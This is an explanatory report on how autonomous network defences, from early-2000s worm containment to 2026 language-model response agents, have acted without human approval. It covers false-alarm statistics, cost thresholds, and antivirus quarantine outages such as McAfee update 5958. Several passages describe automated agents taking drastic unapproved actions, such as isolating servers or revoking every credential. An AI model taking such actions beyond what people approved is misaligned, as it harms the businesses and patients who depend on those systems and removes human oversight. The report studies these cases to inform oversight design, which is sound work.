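# The track record of autonomous network defence acting without human approval

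## What autonomous network defence is and how its record can be judged

Autonomous network defence systems detect threats or faults on a computer network and act on them without a person approving the action. They quarantine files, block traffic, cut machines off from the network, repair software and reroute connections. They range from the worm defences of the early 2000s to the response agents of 2026, some of which run on large language models. Organisations accept these systems because attackers often move faster than staff can respond, but worry about them because a wrong action can stop a business as thoroughly as an attack can.

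*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) describes an invented but typical case. A defence agent detects a burst of file renaming on a company's application server. Mass renaming is a common sign of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that its operators can demand money for the key. The agent cuts the server off from the network, ends the open sessions and freezes the account that runs the server's programs. But the renaming came from a data migration that the company had approved, and the company's customers lose the service. The agent worked as designed, but nobody had entered the migration in the data it relied on.

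### Detecting, deciding, acting

Every system of this kind repeats a three-step cycle that starts with telemetry, the logs, measurements and traces that machines and network devices produce. Some detectors compare telemetry with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, so they miss attacks that nobody has described yet. Others learn what is usual for a user or a machine and flag departures from it. They can catch new attacks, but they also flag legitimate activity that is unusual.

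In the deciding step, the system uses these signals to choose what to do. Microsoft's *Improving AI-based defenses to disrupt human-operated ransomware* (2022) describes how Defender for Endpoint, the company's security product for laptops and servers, makes this choice. The product calculates one score from a statistical analysis of alerts across the whole organisation, another from a graph that links suspicious events on different devices, and a third from close monitoring of the individual device. It combines the scores until there is enough confidence that an attack is under way. Acting is then technically simple, because it only requires sending a command to a firewall, to the security program on a laptop or to the directory that controls logins.

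*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes a prototype with clearly separated steps. After a sensor raises an alert, a language model investigates using a fixed number of telemetry queries and must return a report in a prescribed format. The model never acts on the firewall directly. A block reaches the network only after ordinary code has checked that the report has the required fields and that the requested action is on an approved list.

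In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) add learning as a fourth step and reserve the word "agentic" for systems that choose among several responses. This excludes playbooks, which are fixed sequences of if-then instructions. The distinction matters when deciding who is responsible for a mistake, but this report counts both agentic systems and playbooks that run without confirmation as autonomous, because either can take down a server.

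People can have three levels of control over the cycle. A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A person on the loop can stop an action while it runs, and a person out of the loop learns of it afterwards, if at all. By the definition above, a defence is autonomous only in the last two cases. Ghanem (2026) observes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that most disputes about "human oversight" are really about whether the speaker means approval or supervision.

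Commercial products differ in what they do without human approval. NetApp's *Determine whether a ransomware attack is real in ONTAP*, part of the manual for the company's storage software, explains that the software detects abnormal activity and saves a snapshot of the data on its own, but leaves the customer to decide whether the attack is real because it cannot determine this for certain. IS Decisions' *Detect Ransomware with FileAudit*, the guide to a file-monitoring product, tells the administrator to attach a script that logs the offending user off before anyone reads the notification.

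Researchers also disagree about which position suits which action. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) gives isolating malware and revoking access as examples of work with the human out of the loop. Ghanem would let software isolate a production machine without a person's approval only if someone supervises it and the automatic restoration has been tested. Supervision can be nominal, because a person on the loop can reverse but not prevent an isolation that takes effect in milliseconds.

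### The scale of actions

What a mistake costs depends on the action. The table runs roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Action | What it does | What a mistake costs | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notifies staff and changes nothing on the network | Minutes of attention | Nothing to undo |
| Throttle | Slows traffic or logins from one source | Slow service for some users | Lift the limit |
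| Block | Drops traffic from or to an address | A customer or supplier loses contact | Delete the rule or let it expire |
| Quarantine a file | Moves a file out of the reach of programs | A program stops; without a system file the machine may not start | Restore the file, if the machine still runs |
| Isolate a host | Cuts one machine off from the network | Everyone who depends on that machine loses it | Reconnect it, remotely or on site |
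| Revoke credentials | Cancels passwords, keys or sessions | People and programs lose access to many services at once | Issue new credentials |
| Patch | Changes the software itself | New faults, which may surface weeks later | Reinstall the old version; corrupted data stays corrupted |
| Reroute | Sends traffic over other paths | Congestion or lost connections well beyond the faulty link | Restore the old routes |
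| Strike back | Interferes with the machine that seems to be attacking | Damage to a third party whose machine the attacker had hijacked | Largely out of the defender's hands |

The order is only rough, because more severe actions are not always harder to reverse. Isolating a server is drastic, but a single command may reconnect it. A patch that looks harmless can cause damage that a rollback (restoring the earlier state) will not repair.

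Scope can matter more than the type of action. Barbieri and colleagues point out that quarantining one user's session, blocking part of a network and adding an entry to a global deny-list differ in blast radius, meaning the number of machines, users or services that one wrong action can affect. Kang and colleagues give an extreme example in which the clocks on some machines drift after maintenance and the one-time codes staff type at login stop matching. An agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes every credential in the organisation. Slowing the logins down or asking for further proof of identity would have addressed the same suspicion with far less disruption.

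### Why most alarms are false

How often a system acts on a false alarm depends at least as much on how rare attacks are as on how good its detector is. For example, a network might have 1,000,000 harmless events and 10 attacks a day, with a detector that catches every attack and raises a false alarm on only 0.1 per cent of the harmless events. A system that acted on every alarm would then take 10 right actions and 1,000 wrong ones each day. The detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks, would be 10 in 1,010, or just under 1 per cent.

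In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for computer security. The fallacy in the title is the common habit of judging a test by its accuracy and forgetting how rare the thing is that it looks for. If b is the share of events that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the detector catches and f the share of harmless events that set it off, Bayes' theorem gives the precision as

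bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

When very few log records come from intrusions, false alarms far outnumber real ones unless the false-alarm rate is also very low. Axelsson assumed a small site with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even with perfect detection, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and two-thirds at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

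Detecting more attacks barely improves precision. In the example with ten attacks, detecting all of them instead of half raises precision only from about 0.5 per cent to about 1 per cent, while cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold raises it to 50 per cent. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognise attacks.

Axelsson assumed that a security officer would read the alarms, and expected the officer to stop believing them long before precision fell to 2 per cent. Automatic response removes this check, because software acts on the thousandth false alarm exactly as it did on the first. If the response is to isolate the affected machine, a thousand false alarms that would only have wasted an analyst's time instead disconnect a thousand machines.

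Figures from practice are at least as unfavourable as Axelsson's assumptions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied a working security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks. They counted 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, and 227 reports of true attacks between 2002 and 2022. Because the periods differ, the two numbers don't give an exact rate, but even if all 227 attacks had fallen in the later period, there would have been only one for roughly every 500,000 alerts. This ratio is not the precision of the alerts, since a single attack can set off many alerts and many of the rest record real attempts that failed. Still, true attacks are too rare among the alerts to justify isolating a machine every time one is raised.

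Designers can avoid this problem by requiring more evidence before a system acts. Suppose a second test, with the same 0.1 per cent error rate, examines the 1,010 alarms and confirms all the real ones. If its errors are independent of the original detector's, about one false alarm survives and precision rises from 1 to 91 per cent. This is why Microsoft's product uses three scores, and why Kang and colleagues propose requiring two independent signs of ransomware before any containment in the migration case. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because a bulk migration renames files, loads the disk and runs at an odd hour, all at once. Three detectors that each respond to one of these oddities will all produce a false alarm at the same time.

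A defender can also gather more evidence by waiting before responding, though this gives an attacker more time too. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes detection useless, and proposes policies that set how long to wait.

### When acting pays

Low precision does not by itself condemn automatic action. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm that acting prevents if it is, and C the cost of acting wrongly if it is not. Acting brings an expected benefit of pH and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so it pays when

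pH > (1 − p)C.

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(H + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + H).

This is a standard result in the theory of decisions with unequal errors. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the same threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

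Suppose that isolating an office laptop needlessly costs $200 in lost work and that stopping ransomware there saves $50,000. The threshold is 200/50,200, or 0.4 per cent, so isolation is worthwhile even at the 1 per cent precision of the example above. The threshold is much higher for a hospital server that holds medication orders, because isolating it needlessly delays treatment and sends ambulances elsewhere. If that costs $600,000 and stopping an attack saves $2,000,000, the threshold is 23 per cent, and a system with the same 1 per cent precision should not isolate the server.

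The dollar figures are only illustrations, and real ones are hard to obtain. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (2002), Lee, Fan and colleagues warned that pricing every factor tends to mislead, and used relative scores instead. They gave an intruder who gains full control of a machine from outside a damage score of 100 and a response score of 60. A simple scan for open ports scored 2 for damage and 5 for response, so their model only logs it. They also counted the burden of responding to a true alarm, since isolating a machine interrupts work even when the alarm is right. In the rule above, that burden has to be subtracted from H.

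The rule also explains why NetApp's software takes snapshots on its own but leaves a person to decide whether to shut users out of their files. A snapshot does almost no harm if the alarm is false, so C and the threshold are both close to zero, and the software can take one on very weak evidence of an attack. C is high for shutting users out.

Waiting for approval also does harm, because H shrinks as the attack proceeds. In 2022 the data-analysis company Splunk timed how long ten families of ransomware took to encrypt about 100,000 test files. Splunk's *Gone in 52 Seconds…and 42 Minutes* gives a median of 5 minutes 50 seconds for LockBit, just under an hour for Conti and nearly two hours for Maze. Suppose that the alarm comes as the encryption starts, that damage grows in proportion to the number of files lost, and that approval takes five minutes. By the time approval comes, LockBit has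 encrypted six-sevenths of the hospital's files, H has fallen from $2,000,000 to about $286,000, and the threshold for isolation has risen from 23 to 68 per cent. Conti would have encrypted only about 8 per cent of the files in the same five minutes.

A reviewer, however, prevents mistakes. If the reviewer is always right, asking for approval avoids (1 − p)C in needless isolations but adds pL, where L is the harm the attack does during the wait. Acting without approval is then better only when p exceeds C/(C + L), which is the earlier formula with L in place of H. For the hospital server, the threshold is 26 per cent at LockBit's speed and 78 per cent at Conti's. For the laptop, it is below 5 per cent in both cases, so waiting for a person is seldom worth it.

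Human reviewers are sometimes wrong. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed real alarms to twelve employees of a security operations centre, who judged 83 per cent of cases correctly but seldom gave a correct justification. The sample was small. Reviewers probably make more mistakes when attacks are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which some participants trained on a set of alarms where 52 per cent were attacks, and others on a set where 12 per cent were. Both groups then judged a set where 32 per cent were attacks. Those who had trained on fewer attacks caught fewer of them and raised more false alarms.

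Reviewers may have less time than the five minutes assumed above. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to another, an interval known as breakout time. The shortest breakout time was 27 seconds, which is too short for any approval procedure, though many can be completed within 29 minutes.

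The break-even rule's one serious weakness is that it treats each alarm separately. Isolating a thousand laptops on a thousand separate days costs a firm a thousand times $200, but isolating them all in the same minute stops the firm and costs it far more. False alarms do arrive together, because many machines run the same detector with the same update. In March 2022, Microsoft Defender flagged Microsoft's own Office files as ransomware for many customers at once, as ITPro reported in *Microsoft Defender drops "downpour" of false ransomware alerts on customers*. C therefore has to include the chance that the same mistake is happening everywhere.

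### The missing denominator

Applying the rule to a real system requires p, which comes from counting how many times the system acted and how often it was right. Outsiders almost never have either number. They hear about the outages because a wrong action that takes down a service brings news coverage, angry customers and often a post-incident report, whereas a correct isolation leaves only a line in a log. Ten known outages would be a poor record for a system that had acted ten thousand times but a good one for a system that had acted a hundred million times, and outsiders cannot tell which case they are seeing.

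Successes are also uncertain because, once a system has cut a machine off, nobody can observe what the attack would have done, or always establish that it was an attack. The vendor usually decides what counts as a stopped threat and which figures to release. CrowdStrike's breakout times may well be accurate, but the company sells fast response and outsiders cannot check the figures independently.

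Counts of false alarms also define "false" differently. Many analysts separate an alarm with no real cause from a benign trigger, where a rule correctly detects something the organisation has chosen to tolerate, such as an outdated program on a machine that needs it. A vendor can count a benign trigger as a correct detection, even if the response took a customer's machine offline and the customer considers that action wrong.

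For a quarter of a century, researchers have struggled to get the data they need. Axelsson had difficulty finding any figures on how often intrusions occur, and American export rules prevented him from examining the data behind the most ambitious test of intrusion detectors then available. In 2024, Yang and colleagues still described real-world data as hard to obtain because organisations consider them sensitive.

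Experiments do report how many trials were run, but they often test only attacks and not harmless activity. Barbieri and colleagues ran their prototype 18 times against a simulated ransomware attack. In 13 trials it blocked the attacker's connection and contained the attack, in four the model's report failed the format check, and in one the model decided that no action was needed. Because every trial contained an attack, the results don't show how often the agents would block an innocent connection, and the authors expressly leave that rate out of their scope. They note that a bulk transfer that is theft on one machine may be a scheduled backup on another.

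Contests and laboratory tests also tend to contain far more attacks than any real network, so a detector's precision in a test does not show how precise it will be in use. Faced with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless events, the detector from the earlier example would catch every attack and raise one false alarm, for a precision of 99.9 per cent. On the network with ten attacks among a million harmless events, 99 out of 100 of its alarms would be false.

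## Automatic containment of internet worms, 2001–2009

A worm is a program that copies itself between machines on a network without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. In the early 2000s, the fastest worms could spread across the internet before anyone had worked out what the first alarms meant, so defenders had a strong reason to let software act without human approval.

### Code Red and Slammer

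Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software on 19 July 2001. It probed random internet addresses and copied itself to any vulnerable machine it found. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, counted the machines that tried to contact addresses where no computer existed, a sign of random scanning. They found more than 359,000 in under 14 hours, and over 2,000 new ones a minute at the peak.

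Slammer, also called Sapphire, attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

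Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply before it could attack. Slammer spread faster because it fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. If approval takes five minutes, the number of Code Red infections grows by about a tenth in that time, whereas Slammer infections grew roughly a hundredfold in the first minute.

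The worm carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone overloaded networks. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) mentions failures in Bank of America's cash machines and in the data-entry terminals of the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Network operators reacted quickly by human standards, and within an hour many sites were dropping all traffic to port 1434, the numbered channel that Slammer used. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

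The operators were also lucky that port 1434 carried little other important traffic, so blocking it did almost no harm. If Slammer had used the port for web pages or domain name lookups, the same block could have done more harm than the worm. The argument that attacks are too fast for human approval is more than twenty years old, as is the worry that an automatic block might be worse than the attack.

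### How fast and how widely a defence must act

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), used simulations to work out what an automatic defence would need to achieve. They borrowed a standard model of epidemics. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and r the number of addresses that each infected machine probes per second. The internet then had 2³² possible addresses, so a random probe finds a vulnerable machine with probability N/2³². If i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, it grows at the rate

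di/dt = βi(1 − i), where β = rN/2³².

The simulation of a worm like Code Red assumed 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 scans per second from each infected machine. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine finds a new victim about every 20 minutes, and the infected population doubles about every 14 minutes. The measured doubling time for Code Red was 37 minutes, so the simulation was a fairly demanding test.

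They compared two ways of blocking the worm. Address blacklisting drops all traffic from machines known to be infected. Content filtering drops any packet that contains a signature of the worm. They counted a defence as fully effective if, with 95 per cent certainty, no more than 1 per cent of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

Blacklisting met this standard only if it reacted within 20 minutes. That is how long an infected machine needs to find its next victim, so a slower defence blacklists machines only after they have passed the worm on. Content filtering could take up to two hours, because a single signature stops every copy of the worm. A blacklist cuts off a healthy machine if the detector makes a mistake, and a badly chosen signature also blocks harmless packets. Researchers later showed that attackers could poison the programs that write signatures automatically.

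Faster worms leave much less time to react. At 100 probes a second, blacklisting had to react within 3 minutes and content filtering within 18. At 1,000 probes a second, content filtering had to react within about 2 minutes. Slammer was close to the 1,000-probe case. It had fewer vulnerable machines to find, but each infected one sent about 4,000 probes a second, and the speed of an outbreak depends on the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the probe rate.

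These figures assume that every machine on the internet takes part in the defence. In a more realistic simulation, the Code Red-like worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines when the customer networks of 75 per cent of the internet's separately run networks filtered their traffic. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5 per cent, because most traffic crosses their networks. But even the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18 per cent when the worm sent 100 probes a second, however fast they reacted. They covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks, but the worm spread through the rest.

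### Slowing connections down

Under the break-even rule p > C/(C + H), a designer can make automatic action worthwhile by improving the detector or by lowering C, the loss from acting wrongly. The virus throttle, developed at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol, took the second approach. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson based the throttle on the observation that an infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, mostly to machines it has contacted recently.

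*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working version. The throttle keeps a list of the last five addresses the machine contacted. A connection to one of these goes through at once. If the list is full, a connection to any other address joins a queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the head of the queue, together with any others for the same address. A person who opens several new websites in quick succession may wait a second or two. When the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle refuses all further connections. A worm that tries hundreds of new addresses a second reaches this limit almost immediately.

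In a laboratory test, the throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, after letting one connection through. It took longer to stop slower worms. Williamson and colleagues reported in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin in March 2003 that a test worm making two connections a second ran for 106 seconds and made 104 connections before the throttle stopped it.

They also tested the throttle on harmless activity, a step that many later evaluations of automatic defences left out. Three users ran it for two months and made over 80,000 connections. About 98 per cent went through without delay, and the longest delay, which occurred once, was five seconds. The users noticed nothing. Three people are a small sample, however, and some legitimate machines behave like worms. The article lists web crawlers, network scanners and the servers that look up internet names. If one of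 these fills the queue, the throttle stops delaying its connections and cuts it off completely, which does as much harm as any other wrongful isolation.

A worm can also escape detection by slowing down, as the analyst Ed Moyle pointed out in TechNewsWorld's *HP Claims Virus Throttler Snuffs Out Worms*. This only partly defeats the throttle, because a slower worm gives people time to respond. In the epidemic model above, infections by a Code Red that made one probe a second would double only every 2.3 hours.

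Getting people to install the throttle was the harder problem, because it protects only the machines that its host might infect, not the host itself. In a test network of 16 computers without the throttle, Nimda infected every machine in about 20 minutes. Installing the throttle on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow the worm. With three-quarters throttled, Nimda reached only about half the machines in the same time, and with all of them throttled it didn't spread.

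Hewlett-Packard (HP) announced a commercial version in February 2004 and shelved it that August. According to IT World Canada's *HP puts choke hold on virus throttling product*, the throttle required operating system changes that HP could not make to Windows. HP's chief technology officer also found the product harder to sell because it acts only after a virus has got in. HP later solved the Windows problem and planned a release for early 2005 on its servers and network switches. A later HP switch manual warns against using the feature with network-management scanners and file-sharing programs, whose bursts of traffic it could misidentify as a worm.

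### Checking an alert before acting on it

In *Vigilante*, Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2005) tried to raise p, the probability that an alarm is real. They argued that defences inside the network have too little information, because traffic does not show which software flaw a worm exploits. Such defences can miss worms whose traffic looks normal and block innocent traffic that looks suspicious.

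In Vigilante, some machines serve as detectors. They run ordinary programs and track data from the network as it moves through each program's memory. If a program is about to execute this data as instructions, rather than just process it, the program is under attack. The detector then broadcasts a self-certifying alert that identifies the vulnerable program and includes the messages that exploit it.

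Each machine that receives the alert replays the messages against an isolated copy of its own program, after replacing the attacker's code with a harmless test function. If the test function runs, the machine is vulnerable, so it creates a filter that blocks messages exploiting the flaw. If the function doesn't run, the machine ignores the alert. An attacker therefore can't cause a block by sending a false alert.

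This is much stronger evidence than an unusual pattern of traffic, but it is only available for attacks that exploit a flaw in a program. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password uses the software as its makers intended. A replay also could not show whether a burst of file renaming is ransomware or an approved migration, because the program performs the same operations in both cases.

### Patching a program while it runs

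Vigilante blocks harmful messages but leaves the flaw in place. Perkins, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Automatically patching errors in deployed software*, went further with ClearView, which repairs the program. It needs neither the source code nor a person's help, and it works in five steps:

1. While the program runs normally, ClearView learns rules that always hold, for example that a certain number is never negative.
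2. A monitor detects that something has gone wrong, such as an attempt to run an attacker's code.
3. ClearView looks for learned rules that the program broke during the failure.
4. It generates several possible patches, each of which forces one of these rules to hold by changing a value or the program's next step.
5. It applies a patch, watches how the program behaves and keeps the patch that works best.

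The fifth step is an automatic rollback: if the program fails again, ClearView removes the patch and tries another.

An outside red team, a group hired to play the attacker, tested ClearView by attacking computers running the Firefox web browser. The team wrote ten exploits, and ClearView blocked all ten. For seven, it also produced a patch that kept the browser running through the attack. In the other three cases, it stopped the attacker from taking over, but the browser did not keep running. The red team also tried to trick ClearView into adopting a harmful patch, but it detected and discarded the damaging patches.

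ClearView can evaluate a patch only by what it observes afterwards, so it could accept one that keeps the browser running but breaks a feature nobody is using at the time. According to Live Science's *Computers Get Self-Healing Software*, ClearView passes successful patches on to other machines running the same program. This protects those machines before they are attacked, but would also spread a patch with a hidden fault. Ten exploits against one browser are too few to show how often this would happen.

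### Welchia, the worm that patched its victims

In August 2003 an unknown person tried automatic patching on the open internet. A worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows, and Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, reported a second worm that used the same flaw, which security companies called Welchia or Nachi. After breaking into a machine, Welchia deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. It then looked for its next targets by sending pings, short messages that test whether a machine is reachable. According to Silicon Republic's *‘Good worm’ sets out to battle Blaster*, it would uninstall itself once the year reached 2004.

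The search for new targets caused much of the damage. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reported that Welchia disrupted Air Canada's reservation systems, leaving passengers in Vancouver queuing for manual check-in. The worm also interfered with computers that the state of Kentucky used for vehicle registration, food stamps and child support.

The worm reached the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which connected the US Navy's shore bases, on the afternoon of 18 August. Accounts of the damage differ. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services for 50,000 computers were nearly at a standstill. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) reports that many users lost email and internet access, but the network did not fully crash and programs on their own computers still worked. The Navy told IT World Canada that earlier statements about taking the network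 offline were wrong.

The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch for the same flaw and was about to install it that week. The delay left the machines open to Welchia, which installed the patch without testing it. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm (826234)* says the worm installed the patch improperly. It is also doubtful that Welchia was written to help. A warning preserved by the University of North Texas describes a hidden program that waited for outside commands, and suggests that the worm closed the flaw to keep rival worms out.

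There is also no good evidence that Welchia reduced the number of infected machines. The *Sobig-F and Nachia update* from DShield, a project that collects firewall logs, put the number infected with Blaster or Welchia at around 150,000 and reported that it was not falling. Because this figure combines the two worms, it doesn't show how many machines Welchia cleared of Blaster. Many internet providers began blocking Welchia's pings. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who had measured Slammer, thought the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

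Welchia lacked the safeguards that made the laboratory designs tolerable. With the throttle, a false alarm usually causes a delay of a second or two. Vigilante ignores an alert that fails its test, and ClearView withdraws a patch when the program fails again. Welchia did not limit its own traffic or test the patch first, and the machines' owners had no chance to refuse it.

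## Automatic quarantine and the outages it caused, 2006–2026

Most of the worm defences never spread beyond the laboratory, but antivirus programs were already removing files without anyone's approval on ordinary computers worldwide. McAfee, one of several large vendors, helped protect 60 million business users and 75 million consumers in 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. That April, McAfee's program removed part of Windows, and hospitals and police departments lost the use of their computers.

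### How quarantine works

An antivirus program checks files when someone opens them and during scheduled scans, and some products also check programs already running in memory. The program compares files with signatures, which may be strings of bytes from one known virus or looser descriptions meant to catch its variants. Newer products add statistical models or look up the file's reputation on the vendor's servers. If a file matches, the program deletes it or quarantines it by moving it to a folder where nothing can run it, depending on the settings. Nobody confirms the individual case. Staff can restore a quarantined file, but they usually need a backup or the original installation disk to recover a deleted one.

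Signatures go out of date quickly. Prince (2010), in *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*, reported that vendors typically released several signature files a day, too many for some companies to test before installing them. Vendors therefore sent each file to all their customers at once.

When antivirus software quarantines files automatically, the damage from a false positive depends on how many computers have the file. A signature that wrongly matches an obscure program harms a few people, but one that wrongly matches a Windows file harms every customer with that version of Windows, because they all receive the signature on the same day. A vendor's average false-positive rate is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the next mistake will do. Vendors try to prevent the worst mistakes by listing files that the software must never quarantine and by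 testing each update on clean computers first.

### McAfee update 5958

At 6 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 21 April 2010, McAfee released signature file 5958, which contained a new signature for W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks system programs and memory. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the signature also matched svchost.exe, the program Windows uses to run many background services. An alarm about svchost.exe was not unreasonable in itself, because malware often hides in it, as a SANS Internet Storm Center analyst told Krebs on Security (2010).

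The antivirus program blocked and quarantined the file, and Windows shut down with an error, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. Many computers then kept restarting and failing. Others stayed on but lost their network connection or could not use USB devices.

McAfee withdrew the file from its servers for business customers within five hours, then released a corrected signature file and a small extra file that suppressed the false alarm. But computers without a network connection could not download either file, and those that kept restarting could not install them. In Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout*, a former McAfee engineering director said staff had to visit each affected machine and either start it in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, or reinstall everything.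 The head of another technology company estimated that this took about 30 minutes per computer. A security researcher told Dark Reading that Sweden's largest local telephone company had lost 17,000 machines, which would take 8,500 hours to repair at that rate.

The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* reported that the victims included police in Kansas City, the University of Kansas Hospital and about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals. Computers at an emergency response centre in Iowa failed during a disaster recovery exercise. McAfee's support forum went down under the traffic from people seeking repair instructions, and criminals planted malicious pages in search results for those instructions.

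McAfee estimated that the update had affected less than half of one per cent of its business customers and a smaller share of consumers. It refused to say how many computers had failed, and some outsiders guessed as many as 300,000. The percentage doesn't show how many failed, because it counts a telephone company with 17,000 failed computers as one customer. McAfee also pointed out that the fault spared businesses that had left the scanning of running processes switched off, which was the default, so the affected customers were often those that had chosen more thorough scanning.

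The update had passed McAfee's tests. The company publicly blamed a recent change to its test environment, and told business customers that the tests had not covered Service Pack 3 together with version 8.7 of its business product. A month later, a McAfee engineer told a group of angry administrators that a colleague with about 15 years at the company had altered the test environment to match the computers of a government defence customer, and that nobody had changed it back. One of the administrators reported this in 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010). The account is second-hand, but it is consistent with McAfee's public statements.

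The engineer also admitted that McAfee had no quick way to recall a bad file, because copies had already gone out to many servers. The company promised independent audits, three rounds of testing before each release and automatic checks on changes to the test environment. It also planned to list critical system files in its cloud service so that the antivirus program would leave them alone.

### The same mistake at other companies

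McAfee had made a similar mistake four years earlier. On Friday 10 March 2006, its signature file 4715 misidentified Excel, parts of Oracle's database software and many other programs as an old virus called W95/CTX. Administrators described the effects in SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up* (2006). One of them mistook the first alarms for a real outbreak and ordered a scan of every machine on the network, after which the program quarantined hundreds more files on each. The administrator's decision made the outage worse because it was based only on the alarms. McAfee told customers whose settings deleted files to restore them from backups.

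In May 2007 Symantec's Norton products flagged two Windows system files as a trojan, a malicious program disguised as a harmless one. Virus Bulletin's *Norton FP trashes Chinese systems* (2007) reported that the error affected only certain Simplified Chinese versions of Windows XP. The computers kept working until their owners switched them off, then would not restart. MCPmag's *The Day Symantec Couldn't Speak Chinese* (2007) reported that Symantec traced the error to a system that analyses threats and writes signatures automatically. The Norton software on each computer had then acted on the faulty signature.

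On 19 September 2012, a new Sophos antivirus signature wrongly matched many programs that install updates, including Sophos's own, as the company confirmed in *Shh/Updater-B false positive by Sophos anti-virus products* (2012). Sophos soon released a correction, but a reader told The Register (2012) that the quarantined updater could not run to fetch it. Customers who had set the program to move or delete suspicious files fared worse. An employee of a medical facility wrote to the SANS Internet Storm Center that Sophos had removed a component of the electronic health records program, which then crashed whenever anyone opened it. The employee considered this a threat to patients and said they had never seen a virus do comparable damage in 16 years of work.

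Webroot distributed a faulty rule for only 13 minutes on 24 April 2017. In that time its antivirus program quarantined legitimate applications on customers' machines, as Webroot (2017) acknowledged in a series of notices. The company corrected the rule on its own servers but needed until 26 April to write a separate repair program to release the files. It warned customers not to uninstall the product or empty the quarantine, because either step would destroy the files.

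On 13 January 2023, Microsoft Defender deleted shortcuts from Start menus and taskbars. The deletions came from a rule meant to stop macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling Windows functions directly. According to Microsoft's own account, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), only customers who had set the rule to block lost shortcuts, not those using audit mode, which records a match without acting on it. The corrected update did not restore the shortcuts, so Microsoft published scripts to recreate them, which had reached version 5.0 ten days later.

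Microsoft's latest mistake of this kind followed a real attack in April 2026, when criminals obtained certificates from DigiCert and used some of them to sign malware. DigiCert's certificates let computers recognise genuine software and websites. The company revoked 60 certificates, and Microsoft quickly added a detection to Defender to protect customers, but it was too broad, according to Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*. After an update on 30 April, Defender also flagged two of DigiCert's root certificates, which Windows uses to check all the others the company issues. Writing for DigiCert, Hanspal (2026) confirmed the error in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* and expected the next update to restore the certificates automatically. By then, some organisations had mistaken the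 alarm for a real infection and rebuilt whole systems.

The table sets these cases side by side. The figures for scale come from vendors, resellers and customers, and no independent body checked them.

| Update | What it flagged | What the software did | Reported scale | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee 4715, March 2006 | Excel, Oracle tools and many other programs | Quarantined or deleted them | 3,700 files on about 100 computers at one site | Restore tool after four days |
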